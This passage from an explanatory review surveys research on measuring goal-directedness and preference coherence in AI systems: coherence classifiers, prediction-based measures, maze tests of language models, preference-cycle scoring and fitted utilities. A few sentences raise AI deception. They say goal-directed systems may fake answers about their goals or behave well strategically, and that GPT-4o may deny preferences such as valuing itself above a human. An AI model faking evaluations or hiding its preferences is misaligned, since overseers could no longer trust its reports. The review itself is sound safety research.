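A classifier output of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and an output of 0.8 gives 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the output is close to 1, small errors in it cause large errors in the score. For example, 0.99 gives 99, but 0.999 gives 999. One suggested remedy is to add an intermediate way of generating policies, compare each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios.

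They also prefer sparse rewards, which are zero for most moves. A reward that covers only a few moves explains a policy more simply than one that needs a separate number for every move, which can justify very convoluted behaviour. A sparse reward also requires foresight, since the robot may have to make several unrewarded moves to reach a rewarded one. In their version, the number of rewarded moves is random, from one to all of them, so on average about half the moves still carry a reward.

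### What the classifier picked up

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 worlds, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic result, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. The researchers computed optimal policies for a sparse random reward in half the worlds and assigned random policies in the other half. They gave the classifier either the raw policy or summary features they had chosen, but not the rewards.

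The best single predictor was the number of self-loops, which are states where the policy stays forever. Solved policies had fewer of them. The second best was the number of outgoing moves available from the states the policy visits, which was higher for solved policies, and the third was the number of steps before the policy enters a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

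Xu, Ngo and Soto, with low confidence, connect these features with the earlier finding by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. A more mundane explanation also fits. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, wherever those are, while a solved policy stays only where that is the best option. Counting self-loops is therefore a good way to tell random policies from solved ones, but it doesn't test consistency, since the robot that always changes rooms has no self-loops.

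The method also worked less well outside this setting. The classifiers couldn't distinguish policies solved for sparse rewards from those solved for dense ones. In worlds with random transition probabilities, 10,000 random rewards gave almost 10,000 different optimal policies, with the most common appearing between one and three times. Xu, Ngo and Soto describe this distribution as roughly uniform, which would leave little for a coherence score to measure. But if these worlds also had about a million policies, the test could easily have missed real differences, because a policy with a score of 20 would appear only 0.2 times on average in 10,000 draws.

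Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried the method on policies trained with reinforcement learning in Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and 6 actions. In it, a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Solving exactly for each random reward was no longer practical, so they trained 50 agents on sparse rewards, which covered 1% of the states, and 50 on dense rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. A graph neural network learned to tell the resulting policies apart.

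Xu and Rivera then gave such classifiers other kinds of policies, with mixed results. The classifiers rated agents trained on the ordinary taxi reward as more like solved policies than random ones, as expected. But when Xu and Rivera replaced about half of those agents' staying actions with moves, the rating rose, which surprised them. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its behaviour fitted no long-range values on Wentworth's definition. This should have lowered the rating, but it hardly changed. It also hardly changed when they altered every action while preserving only whether the taxi moved or stayed.

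Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were tracking something other than Wentworth's kind of coherence, such as how often a policy stays in the same state. The shortcut available in the ten-state worlds therefore seems to have worked in the larger one too. They call these experiments inconclusive and add that it is hard to find agreed examples of goal-directed and undirected policies for testing a classifier.

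Xu and Rivera also questioned the definition itself. During ordinary taxi training, the gap between an action's estimated value and the discounted value of the best next action grew, whereas it should shrink towards zero under Wentworth's equation. This is weak evidence against the equation, because the taxi loses a point on most steps, so even a perfect driver's estimates would show a gap of about one. Xu and Rivera concede that the comparison is probably unfair.

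Finally, they fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, using either every token of the text as the training signal or only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the model's internal activations could tell the versions apart on a second maths dataset, with accuracy above 70% for the models trained on every token. This tests how much of the text went into the training signal, and a model that learned from one token per problem doesn't necessarily have a long-range goal.

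### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict what the thing does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the improvement in prediction from assuming that a system pursues a utility function *U*, compared with guessing at random:

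$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions, $n_D$ is the number of actions available at decision *D*, and $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing *U* imperfectly would take the action the system took. β sets how reliably this agent pursues *U*, and the measure uses the value of β that best predicts the system's actions.

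One example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its behaviour has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

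Xu, Ngo and Soto average over random rewards, so a policy scores well if it is optimal for many of them. MacDermott and colleagues look for the single utility function in a chosen set that best predicts the behaviour. An agent devoted to one very unusual goal could therefore score badly on the first measure but well on the second. Such an agent is much closer to the one in the safety argument.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small windy grid where an agent must reach a goal without going over a cliff. When the agent's share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, its score, measured against the true reward, fell from 2.4 to 0.20. For optimal agents, widening the goal from one square to three lowered the score from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score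 stayed between about 32 and 35 as the goal widened, because the agents always went for the nearest goal squares and so looked like agents with a narrower goal.

Shah's objection applies again if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, because then every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore mean little. The score also depends on which situations come up. If the robot that always changes rooms starts in A and makes an even number of moves, it always ends in A, so it gets some credit for pursuing A. It gets no such credit if its starting room is chosen at random.

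### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities towards a given goal. That lets them separate a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't fully try. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of capabilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

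In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and its measured skills would allow 18 cm, the score is 2/3, because the model gained 2 cm over random out of a possible 3 cm. The 18 cm figure comes from testing each skill separately and simulating an agent that combines them as well as it can.

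The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task, though they measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only a little. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are more informative about the method than about current systems.

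*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-oss-20b could find its way to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15. This is the same model whose Moral Machine choices formed the cycle of athlete, executive and old woman. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 trials.

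They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials, but it picked up the key in 17%. About 3% of its moves were wrong, and 75% of those went towards the key, so the key was a mild distraction. The effect was larger in a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of trials, compared with 75.5% without a key.

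A model that contradicts itself about whom to sacrifice can still pursue a goal quite reliably in a maze. The two tasks are very different, and one model doesn't establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to doubt that cycles in a model's stated choices show it won't steer toward a goal. The goals in these tests also came from the prompt, so the tests measure how well a model pursues an assigned goal, while the safety worry is about goals that nobody gave it. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a model has such goals, because a system with other goals might behave well when that served them. They also decoded the model's internal activations and found a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves.

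### Stopping training at a threshold

Xu, Ngo and Soto propose stopping training at a coherence threshold, and hope that developers could eventually do this with frontier models. They point out that testing a system's goals makes little sense before it has any, and that a system with goals may fake its answers about them. Xu and Rivera suggest that developers also measure goal-directedness when they evaluate potentially dangerous models, though they stress that their work is preliminary.

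The taxi experiments show a serious problem with using this score as a stopping rule. In one test, Xu and Rivera used the classifier that compares sparse with dense rewards to rate agents after different amounts of training. The rating stayed near zero for any amount beyond about ten episodes. They count this as a good sign because it suggests that briefly trained agents, which take little compute to train, could serve as examples for the classifier. But a stopping rule needs a score that changes as the agent turns from a beginner into a competent driver. A developer could also trigger the rule, or keep it from triggering, by changing how often an agent stands still.

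The computation required is another obstacle. The classifier needs many examples of policies trained on random rewards, and training hundreds of frontier models to calibrate a warning about a single model would be too expensive. Xu, Ngo and Soto say that finding near-optimal policies for real-world rewards may be computationally impossible. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need random rewards, but it requires running alternative policies in the environment, and they warn that the measure may be intractable in large environments.

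Another worry is that short-sighted systems could look coherent without planning far enough ahead to be dangerous. Xu, Ngo and Soto offer a loose argument that such policies will get low scores. A cleaner version of the argument applies in their basic setting. An agent that cares only about the next step takes the move with the highest immediate reward, and if the rewards are independent and random, every move is equally likely to have the highest. Such agents are therefore distributed over the possible policies exactly as random ones are, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Real rewards aren't independent, however. Prices have a lot of structure, so the policy of a trading program that looks one second ahead could look far from random.

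Xu, Ngo and Soto acknowledge that reaching high reward in a toy world is different from having large effects on the real one. Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness in the toy world would not show whether a policy could have such effects. A chess program, for example, reliably steers towards checkmate against an opponent trying to prevent it. Measured only on the board, it would be highly goal-directed, but that would be no reason to stop its training.

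## How cycles are scored and what causes them

Most studies that give a language model a coherence score do it by looking for preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, for example, both calculate the chance that a model's choices among three randomly drawn options form a cycle. This is the cycle probability. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that the model chooses A over B, and its answers are independent of one another, then

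$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})(1-p_{CA}).$$

The first term covers the cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and the second covers the same cycle in reverse. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by asking each question several times, then average the result over many sets of three options, or triples. A lower average means higher coherence.

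| Case | $p_{AB}$ | $p_{BC}$ | $p_{CA}$ | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 |
| Firm cycle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73 |
| Weak cycle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28 |
| Firm ranking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0098 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.01 |

The firm ranking and the firm cycle get very different scores, but indifference and the weak cycle score almost the same. The indifferent model has no preferences among the three options, while the weakly cyclic model has preferences that no utility function fits. Ten answers per pair are too few to detect this difference, because the indifferent model would choose each option in a pair about five times and the weakly cyclic model would choose its preferred option about six times.

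Adding more options makes this worse. If 51 options are arranged in a circle and a model always prefers each option to the next 25 clockwise, its choices contain the most three-way cycles possible with definite choices among 51 options. Those cycles still make up only 5,525 of the 20,825 triples, or 26.5%. A model that tossed a coin for every choice would average 25%. So on a long list of options, a model with thoroughly circular preferences scores nearly the same as one with no preferences.

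The score also depends on how decisive a model is. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, and chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. Its cycle probability is 0.17. A newer model with the same ranking, but with probabilities of 95%, 95% and 99%, scores 0.01. Neither model has circular preferences, so a fall in the score from one generation of models to the next may only mean that the newer models are more decisive.

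A very low average is easier to interpret. Each triple on which the model is wholly indifferent adds 0.25 to the total before averaging, so an average below 0.01 means the model is wholly indifferent on fewer than 4% of the triples.

### Position bias

A model that always picks the option listed first also scores 0.25 when researchers ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers. This is because every option wins exactly half its comparisons, as it would with an indifferent model.

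If researchers present each pair of options in only one order, the score depends on which order they choose. For example, a model that always picks the first option will pick A from "A or B", B from "B or C", and A from "A or C", which is a perfect ranking. If the last question is "C or A" instead, the model picks C, which creates a cycle.

A weaker bias can turn a coherent ranking into a cycle. Suppose a model's scores are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.2 for C, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 1. If the options always appear in alphabetical order, A beats B by 1 to 0.5, B beats C by 1.5 to 1.2, and C beats A by 1.2 to 1. If each pair is instead shown in both orders and the results are averaged, A and B split their comparisons evenly, as do B and C, while C always beats A. This removes the cycle, but the even splits hide the model's preferences for B over A and C over B.

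Mazeika and colleagues think that position bias often expresses indifference. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. The direction of the bias varies between models, with GPT-4o leaning towards "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B" on pairs where they had no firm preference. Averaging over both orders also helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices, as one would expect if answering "A" in both orders means indifference.

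*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares a system called JEV with language models on replications of political science studies, also found the bias mostly in close decisions. When JEV gave its chosen statement a probability between 50% and 70%, swapping the two statements changed the winner 11% of the time. The rate fell to 1.4% for probabilities between 70% and 85%, and above 95% the winner never changed in 12,103 pairs.

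But always answering "A" doesn't prove strict indifference. GPT-4o might instead have a preferential gap between money and cars, in which case an extra dollar would not create a preference, or it might have a weak preference that the position bias hides. Averaging gives 50–50 in all these cases. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their 20 models, and a high cycle probability for one of these may reflect the order of the options.

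### Measuring the size of the circular part

A cycle count treats each triple as either a cycle or not. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a way to measure how much of a set of comparisons is circular. One version first converts each probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that an even split becomes 0 and a 90% preference becomes about 2.2.

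In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common random utility model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores, $s_A - s_B$. Going round a triangle, these differences cancel:

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0.$$

If the observed log-odds around a cycle don't add up to zero, their sum is the circular part. For three options, the method subtracts a third of this sum from each comparison, and the adjusted log-odds fit a ranking exactly. Jiang and colleagues extend this to any number of options by using least squares to find the scores that best fit all the comparisons. Mathematicians call this split between a ranking and a circular part a Hodge decomposition.

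Suppose a model prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 1, and C to A by 0.5. These preferences add up to 3.5 around the cycle, so the circular part of each comparison is 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Circular part | Ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| B over C | 1 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| C over A | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 |

The squares of the observed log-odds add up to 5.25, and those of the circular part add up to 4.08, so about 78% of the total is circular. The ranking part puts A first, C second and B last, even though the model chooses B over C when asked directly. Counting cycles would give one here. Splitting the log-odds also shows that the best ranking accounts for only 22% of the total, so it is a poor summary of the model's preferences.

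The split can also distinguish indifference from a weak cycle. For the indifferent model, all three log-odds are 0, so both parts are 0. For the model that chooses at 0.6, the log-odds are all about 0.41 and entirely circular. The firm cycle at 0.9 is also entirely circular, but its log-odds are more than five times as large, so researchers need to report the size of the circular part as well as its share.

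Preferences can be partly circular without containing a cycle. If a model prefers A to B by 2 and B to C by 2, a Bradley–Terry ranking implies that it prefers A to C by 4. If it prefers A to C by only 1, its choices still fit the order A, B, C, so the cycle count is zero. In the split, however, a third of the squared total is circular, because the preference for A over C is weaker than the other two imply.

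Jiang and colleagues used the method to find out which parts of a ranking to trust. They compared six films using Netflix ratings, measuring each preference as the difference between the shares of viewers who favoured each film. By this measure, 30% of the squared total was circular. The circularity mostly involved the comparison of *Witness* with *October Sky*. In two of the triangles containing that pair, the circular part was more than three times as large as the gap between the two films in the overall ranking. The ranking was therefore not a good reason to put one above the other, though both could still belong above *Dune*.

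Another of their examples resembles a money pump. If someone changes dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars, the logarithms of the three exchange rates add up to the logarithm of the factor by which the money has grown. For seven major currencies, Jiang and colleagues found that every such total was zero, up to rounding, so nobody could profit from these loops. If the totals had not been zero, counting the profitable loops would not have shown how much a trader could gain.

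The circular share needs careful interpretation, though. A ranking of 50 options uses only 49 independent score differences to fit 1,225 pairs. If the log-odds were pure noise with equal variance, about 96% of the squared total would be circular on average, so researchers have to compare the result with that of noise alone. The measure also counts some harmless patterns as circular. In the firm ranking in the first table, the model chooses A over C 99% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry scores would imply 99.99%. This makes 11% of the squared total circular, even though the model ranks the options consistently. If a model gives the same answer every time, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers must cap them or use differences in probability, as in the film example.

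Some researchers now allow for cycles when they model preferences for training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to the usual reward score for each answer. On test questions with several equally good answers, the combined model scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for a purely transitive one.

### Testing for a single noisy ranking

Anyone who fits a random utility model assumes that cycles come from noise around a single ranking. Researchers can test this assumption, because it limits the probabilities that can occur together. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

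$$p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \;\text{ and }\; p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The gap between A's and C's scores is at least as large as the gap between B's and C's, so noise should reverse the order no more often. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the model choose A over C at least half the time. A model that did so 60% of the time would satisfy the weak condition but fall 20 percentage points short of the strong one.

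The strong condition is much harder to meet. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the weak condition held in 98.37% of 11,841 triples and the strong condition in 80.21%. JEV reliably picked which of two items came out ahead, but was less reliable about the size of the gap.

Chawla and colleagues used the strong condition to test whether a single ranking could explain the cycles of seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Besides the Moral Machine dilemmas and the city comparisons, the models judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

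For each triple, they measured how far the choice between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked item fell short of the strong condition, and averaged the results. Even a model with one ranking will show some shortfall, because its observed frequencies vary by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that predicts the probability of one item beating another from the gap between their overall win rates, allowing any shape that never went down. They used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial data sets and checked whether the real shortfall was larger than the artificial ones.

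The shortfall was larger than chance would predict for nearly every combination of model and task, and it stayed larger when each wording and order was analysed separately. The excess varied a lot. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, the typical shortfall was about 9 percentage points more than noise would produce. For gpt-oss-20b, the model that chose in a cycle between the athlete, the executive and the old woman, it was 2.6 points more. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points more. That last excess is statistically significant with this many answers but too small to matter much, and it could come from the test itself, which uses win rates as a stand-in for the underlying scores.

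Analysing each order separately doesn't rule out position bias, because a bias can create cycles when the order is fixed, as in the example with the bonus for being listed first. Position bias could therefore account for some of the violations in the separate analyses. The pooled data include both orders equally, which removes a constant bias, but they also mix the four wordings, so differences in wording could account for some of the violations there. A cleaner analysis would take one wording at a time and average over both orders.

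The test also doesn't rule out a single ranking in which some options are noisier than others. Suppose a model always rates B at 1 and C at 0, but its rating of A varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 3. It will choose B over C every time, A over B 57% of the time, and A over C only 69% of the time. That is 31 percentage points short of the strong condition, though the model has one fixed ranking. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fit allow for this, since each outcome has its own variance. But symmetric, independent noise can't produce a true majority cycle, in which each option wins more than half its comparisons with the next. So such noise wouldn't explain gpt-oss-20b's choices about the three people, unless one of those majorities was due to chance in sampling.

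*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from film preferences. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples were cycles, depending on the language model. A Bradley–Terry model with a single ranking would have produced between 16.1% and 19.9%, so the language models were more coherent than a single noisy ranking predicts. The result held under stricter conditions on the size of the probabilities. Part of the disagreement may come from the use of Bradley–Terry as the comparison, because it fixes the shape of the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities and predicts too many accidental cycles if the true curve is steeper. Chawla and colleagues took the shape of their curve from the data, which makes their comparison more demanding. It may also be easier to rank films consistently than to rank people to sacrifice.

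### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a model mixes several coherent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these three a third of the time:

| Ranking, best to worst | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

The model chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its majority choices form a cycle, as the three company directors' votes did. If the model picks a ranking separately for each question, its cycle probability is 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. If it settled on one ranking at the start of a conversation and kept it, its answers within that conversation would never form a cycle.

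There is reason to expect something like this in language models, because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many annotators who may judge the same answers by different standards. Chawla and colleagues compare the result to a parliament. A user who asks a question once gets an answer based on one of the rankings, and the average over many answers may not match any single ranking.

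However, a mixture of rankings can't produce every kind of cycle. A ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so whatever mixture a model uses, the three probabilities can't total more than 2. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, write the same limit as

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1.$$

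The three rankings above reach the limit exactly. The weak cycle at 0.6 totals 1.8, which is below the limit, so a mixture of rankings could explain it. The firm cycle at 0.9 totals 2.7, which is above the limit, so it must have another cause, such as position bias or preferences that are themselves circular.

Preferences can be circular in themselves when someone compares different pairs in different ways. Song and colleagues used gambles from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, including these three:

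- a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00
- a 9 in 24 chance of $4.50
- an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00

A person who ignores small differences in probability will choose a gamble for $5.00 over one for $4.50, and the $4.50 gamble over one for $4.00, because the odds look much the same. But the $4.00 gamble has noticeably better odds than the $5.00 one, so they choose $4.00 over $5.00, which completes a cycle. They will make these choices every time, for the same reasons, and no mixture of rankings could reproduce that.

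Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of such gambles. They wrote the probabilities and prizes in six formats, analysed each format separately, and combined the answers from both orders. For each set of answers, they compared a statistical model that allowed any choice probabilities with two stricter ones, one requiring weak stochastic transitivity and the other a mixture of rankings. They found only 11 clear failures in 600 comparisons, all in versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions. These language models therefore rarely showed the clear cycles that Tversky's gambles can produce. However, they are much older than today's leading models and had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

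Chawla and colleagues estimated the rankings themselves. In their statistical model, a language model first selects one of up to five rankings, some more often than others. It then either picks one of the two items at random or chooses between them according to the gap between their scores in that ranking. They report an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the language model uses each one. If it uses two rankings equally often, the effective number is 2, but if it uses one of them 90% of the time, the number is about 1.4.

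| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

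\* The fit did not converge properly, so the number is unreliable.

A fit with several rankings generally predicted held-back pairs at least as well as a fit with only one, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This is better evidence than a close fit to the original answers, which a more flexible model can always achieve. The method also gave a sensible result for people, whose answers come from many individuals. On the Moral Machine, the main human ranking accounted for 59% of choices and favored saving children and pregnant women. Another ranking, which accounted for 26%, favored saving doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the main human one.

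The exact numbers are less reliable. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, the most it could report. DeepSeek-R1 14B's figure of 4.89 therefore probably indicates many rankings rather than a precise count.

A more serious problem is that the method found a single ranking in eight of the 28 combinations, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise for all eight. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the method found one ranking but the shortfall was about 8 percentage points larger than noise would produce. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking and gpt-oss-20b had nearly four, yet Gemma's excess shortfall was larger. Several rankings may explain some models' cycles, but these cases must have another cause. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that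 noise shared between similar items could look like several rankings. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed the inferred rankings independently, for instance by checking whether a model's written reasoning appeals to different values when it uses different rankings.

### Cycles about facts

Models also violated the strong condition when comparing city populations or half-lives. These questions have correct answers, so the violations can't come from conflicting values.

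Many of the violations involved a few items. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings, nearly level with New York, but 41st out of 50 in the ranking it used most. Triples that included Denver broke the strong condition more than twice as often as the average triple. Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern with Louisville. A model that sometimes ranks Denver among the largest cities on the list and sometimes among the smallest will produce cycles with the cities in between, even if it orders the other cities correctly.

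This makes cycles in preferences harder to interpret. A model asked to choose between two economic policies may contradict itself because it has conflicting values, or because it isn't sure which policy would leave people better off. Either could make its choices look as if they came from several rankings. Removing the cycles would mean changing the model's values in the first case and correcting its beliefs in the second.

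Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives switch between several mistaken rankings, while those with almost none use a single uninformative one. If so, a model could become less coherent as it begins to learn a subject.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes of cycles can operate in the same model, and each check below holds only some of the others constant. The effect of wording is especially hard to isolate, because a new wording may change the question. In the film study, rankings correlated at about 0.85 across different ways of asking which film the model preferred, but at only about 0.3 when the question became which film to recommend to a general audience. A model can answer each question consistently and still appear to contradict itself if researchers pool the answers.

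| Cause | Pattern in the answers | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Even splits in each order, with any cycle changing direction between repetitions | Repeat each question, then improve one option slightly and see whether the model switches to it |
| Position bias | The same position wins after the options change places, mostly in close decisions | Compare the two orders to detect the bias, then average them to remove a constant bias |
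| Wording | Each wording gives its own ranking, and cycles appear only when researchers pool them | Analyse one wording at a time, with both orders averaged |
| Factual error | Violations cluster around a few items, such as Denver | Ask factual questions about those items, then supply the correct facts and repeat the choices |
| Several rankings | Repeated answers split, and the three probabilities round a cycle total no more than 2 | Test whether a mixture of rankings predicts held-back pairs better than one ranking does |
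| Real circularity | The same firm cycle recurs in every wording, with probabilities that total more than 2 | Average over both orders within each wording, supply any relevant facts, and see whether the total stays above 2 |

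## Stated choices between described outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that language models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models forced choices between short descriptions of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact.

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, which is too many to test. The researchers therefore started with a random set of pairs and estimated utilities from the answers. They then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had come up least often. They usually asked each question ten times.

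### Fitting utilities to the answers

They used a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with its own variance σ². To predict a choice between x and y, it first expresses the gap between their means in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ(*z*), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak has 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model picks the horse 84% of the time. If both are 2, it picks the horse 69% of the time. The fitting procedure works backwards, estimating the gap between two mean utilities from how often the model picks each option.

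Mazeika and colleagues compared models by plotting the results against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles, and the probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of higher-scoring models more accurately.

A further test checked whether models value gambles at their expected utility. If the fitted utilities of receiving $0 and $100 are −1 and 0.6, an agent that maximises expected utility should value an even chance of either at −0.2. The researchers offered gambles like this as options, estimated the gambles' utilities from the model's choices, and compared them with the expected values. The difference shrank as MMLU scores rose, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility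 of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

This is better evidence than a low cycle count, because the fit doesn't force gambles to match the gaps between sure outcomes. Some agreement is easy to get, though, since a model that rated descriptions by how good they sounded would probably place a 50% chance of $100 somewhere between $0 and $100.

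However, one result suggests that more capable models may be less consistent over time. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later, GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over the first months and slowly after that. Among the models tested, the more capable ones fitted this curve better. Suppose a model divides a sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at $470 and $455. If it uses the same rule a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. Its choices on any one day fit a single ranking, so counting cycles in them can't detect the conflict between rankings from different days.

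### The claim that values emerge with scale

Exam scores correlate with several signs of consistency across 23 chat models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, which goes beyond the data in a few ways.

The higher-scoring models were larger, but many also came from later generations, with different training data and fine-tuning, so the correlation doesn't show whether size was the cause. Greater decisiveness alone could also have lowered the cycle probability.

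It is harder to assess whether the word "values" is justified. The researchers found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, even across companies, and they suggest that overlapping training data is responsible. We would expect this similarity if capable models had all learned how good or bad people generally consider each outcome. Such a model could rank 500 outcomes consistently by reporting common opinion. People also get many of their values from those around them, so a common origin doesn't prove that the models' values are fake. But a utility function that fits a model's choices well can't show whether the model has a value system or just an accurate picture of everyone else's.

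### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely quoted results concern how models trade off different people's lives. The researchers created outcomes with different quantities of the same good, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that have equal utility. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

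These ratios magnify small differences in utility. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope *a*, one Japanese life is worth

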